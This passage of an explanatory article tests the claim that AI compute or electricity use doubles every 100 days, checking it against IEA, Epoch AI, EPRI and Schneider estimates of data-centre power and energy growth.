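For a single training run, the calculation has two more terms, because training compute is a total and not a rate. Developers can add compute by running the same machine for longer or by keeping its chips busier, and neither requires more power capacity:

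$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training compute}}{\text{growth in efficiency} \times \text{growth in duration} \times \text{growth in utilisation}}$$

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, applied this reasoning to frontier models but left out utilisation. They started with training compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year. Efficiency had improved by 26% to 40% a year, and training runs had lengthened by 26% to 50% a year. The extremes of these ranges imply that power grows between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The historical rate was 2.2-fold a year, a doubling every ten and a half months.

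Running machines for longer reduces the power capacity needed but not the electricity used. If the power drawn by the largest runs rises 2.2-fold a year and the runs also get longer, the electricity each one uses rises about 2.8- to 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. The longer runs have little effect on AI's total consumption, because the same chips would otherwise have been doing other work.

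Epoch AI and EPRI expect the length of training runs to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer while the field moves on. Power might then have to grow up to 2.9-fold a year to keep compute on trend, though developers might accept slower growth in compute instead. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, but they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

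None of this reconciles the two rates in Ammanath's article. If efficiency improved by 40% a year and electricity use grew by 26% to 36% a year, compute could grow only 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year. For compute to double every 100 days with the same growth in electricity use, efficiency would have to improve nine- or tenfold every year.

### The tenfold fall in energy per task

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The drop comes from both better hardware and better software, which needs fewer operations to do the same task. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, software accounts for a factor of about 7.

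Compute figures count the operations that chips perform, so they already reflect the gain from more efficient software. Dividing growth in compute by the whole fall in energy per task would count that gain twice.

The claim would be more plausible if it were about the number of tasks AI performs. If AI performed 12.5 times as many tasks each year and the energy per task fell tenfold, electricity use would grow by 25% a year, close to the bottom of Ammanath's range. The number of tasks could even have grown faster. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity while the energy per task fell tenfold, they must have performed 15 times as many tasks.

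That calculation assumes that the data centres did nothing else and that the mix of tasks stayed the same. But data centres also train models, and people are using AI for more energy-intensive tasks. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning through a problem or carrying out a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Ammanath also wrote about computational power, not the number of tasks.

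Heavier uses of AI also help explain why total electricity use keeps rising. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres now use.

### What if electricity use doubled every 100 days?

The popular version of the claim, that electricity use itself doubles every 100 days, is easy to test. Schneider's estimate for 2023 comes to about 38 TWh, and the table shows what that would become if it grew 12.5-fold a year. For comparison, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) gives 415 TWh for all data centres in 2024. Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025 and would use 3.6% more in 2026.

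| Year | AI, if its use doubled every 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 TWh | – |
| 2024 | 480 TWh | All data centres: 415 TWh |
| 2025 | 6,000 TWh | All data centres: 485 TWh |
| 2026 | 75,000 TWh | The whole world: 29,600 TWh |

The claim was therefore already wrong in 2024, when AI growing at that rate would have needed more electricity than all data centres used. Even if AI's electricity use in 2023 had been only a tenth of the starting figure, doubling every 100 days would have made up the difference in 11 months.

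The claim also fails for the largest machines. According to Epoch AI, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in January 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 13 MW. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, used 280 MW, about 22 times as much. Doubling every 100 days over that period would have multiplied Summit's power by about six million, to more than 20 times the world's average electric power use.

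### What the estimates measure

The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres' use had previously grown by about 12% a year. The IEA bases its estimates mainly on how many servers manufacturers ship.

The 50% rise in 2025 was for AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of AI chips. The IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year, while the total for all data centres roughly doubles to 950 TWh. In its detailed projections, AI-focused data centres use around 465 TWh in 2030, so a tripling implies about 150 TWh in 2025, or an average draw of 17 GW.

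The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, has a slightly higher figure for 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports it as roughly 1,000 TWh for all data centres, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

Epoch AI estimates power capacity instead. It multiplied the number of AI chips of each type sold since 2022 by the maximum power each is rated to draw, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. This gave about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The figure is what all the chips would need if they ran at full power at once.

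Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam who studies the energy use of digital technology, also used chip production to estimate AI's power demand. In a 2025 article in the journal *Joule*, de Vries-Gao wrote that demand could reach 23 GW by the end of that year.

These estimates are closer than they look, because the IEA's is the electricity used over a whole year and Epoch's is the maximum power draw at the end of one. If AI's power capacity doubled from 15 to 30 GW during 2025, it would have averaged about 22 GW, and running it at full power all year would have used about 190 TWh. If the chips and their supporting equipment drew 80% of the maximum, they would have used about 150 TWh, the same as the IEA's figure.

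The match is partly luck, because some AI chips run outside AI-focused data centres, and those data centres also contain other equipment. Some of the chips sold late in 2025 had probably not been installed yet.

The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Installed compute has grown 3.3-fold a year while efficiency has improved by 40% a year, which implies that AI's power capacity has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The IEA's figure for growth in AI-focused consumption is 1.5-fold a year. The older chips missing from Epoch's sales data may account for some of the difference. The IEA's figure also includes equipment other than AI chips, whose electricity use may be growing more slowly. But even at 2.4-fold growth a year, power capacity takes almost ten months to double.

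The biggest sites have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre, counting only computing equipment, had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The IEA, which uses satellite images to track cutting-edge data centres designed for AI, reported in April 2026 that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months.

The fastest of these rates comes from the IEA's November outlook. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the agency was tracking 93 large AI sites by satellite and found that capacity had risen tenfold in two years, which means it doubled about every seven months. This rate is a poor guide to AI as a whole because new sites start from nothing and the sample leaves out the smaller and older data centres that also run AI.

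The table puts these rates together.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres | 2019–2024 | 12% | 6 years |
| Electricity, all data centres | 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity, AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 50% | 20 months |
| Electricity, AI-focused data centres | 2025–2030 (projected) | 25% | 3.2 years |
| AI power, Schneider's forecast | 2023–2028 | 26–36% | 2.3–3 years |
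| Power, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 100% | 12 months |
| Power, frontier training runs | Up to 2025 | 120% | 10.5 months |
| Power capacity, largest single site | Since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months |
| Capacity, large AI sites tracked by satellite | Two years to late 2026 | 220% | 7 months |
| The 100-day claim applied to electricity | Not stated | 1,150% | 3.3 months |

Supply problems make much faster growth unlikely in the next few years. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts think current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. Doubling every 100 days from Epoch's 30 GW would have meant adding nearly 350 GW in 2026.

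Growth could speed up again after 2030, once manufacturers and grid operators have caught up with demand. But in the highest scenario the IEA published in 2025, all data centres together use a little over 1,700 TWh in 2035. If AI's electricity use had doubled every 100 days, it would have passed that level in 2025.

### What companies don't disclose

Better disclosure could settle much of the disagreement. Technology companies generally don't publish the electricity they use for AI separately from their other computing. The IEA had to estimate electricity use at Amazon's data centres from figures on water use. Pilz and colleagues had limited data on the AI chips that Google designs because the company publishes little about where it has installed them.

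Usage is just as hard to measure. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and it has called for more systematic disclosure of energy consumption. Metered data on the electricity AI servers use, split between training and inference, would be especially useful.

Without such data, estimates can change a lot when researchers change their method. Epoch AI and EPRI assumed in their forecast that US data centres had about 5 GW of AI capacity and that this was half the world's total, which implies 10 GW worldwide. Epoch AI's later estimate from chip sales was three times as high. Some of the difference is real growth between the two dates, but probably not all of it.

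### Was the 26% to 36% forecast too low?

Schneider projected that AI's power draw would grow from 4.3 GW in 2023 to between 13.5 and 20 GW in 2028, which implies 7 or 8 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW and de Vries-Gao's figure of 23 GW for the end of 2025 are both above the top of the 2028 range. The IEA's figures imply an average draw of 17 GW in 2025, which is within the 2028 range even though average draw is lower than capacity.

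So Schneider's forecast was probably too low. Schneider's "AI workloads" may not match the IEA's AI-focused data centres, and Schneider's figures could be averages or peaks. But these differences would have to be very large for the forecast to be right, with AI hardware drawing on average only about a third of its maximum power in 2025.

AI's share of data-centre electricity is also rising. Schneider estimates that AI used 8% of data centres' power in 2023 and projects that it will use between 15% and 22% in 2028. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres already accounted for nearly a third of data-centre consumption in 2025.

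Schneider's growth rate has held up better than its figures for total power. In its 2025 projections, the IEA expected the electricity use of servers with AI chips to grow by 30% a year until 2030, which is in the middle of Schneider's range. The IEA's newer projection of 25% a year for AI-focused data centres is just below that range.

However, the IEA's projections start from a much higher level. If their electricity use grew by a steady 25% a year, AI-focused data centres would use about 300 TWh in 2028, compared with Schneider's 118 to 175 TWh. A rate of 26% to 36% may therefore be about right for the late 2020s, but it was too low for 2025.
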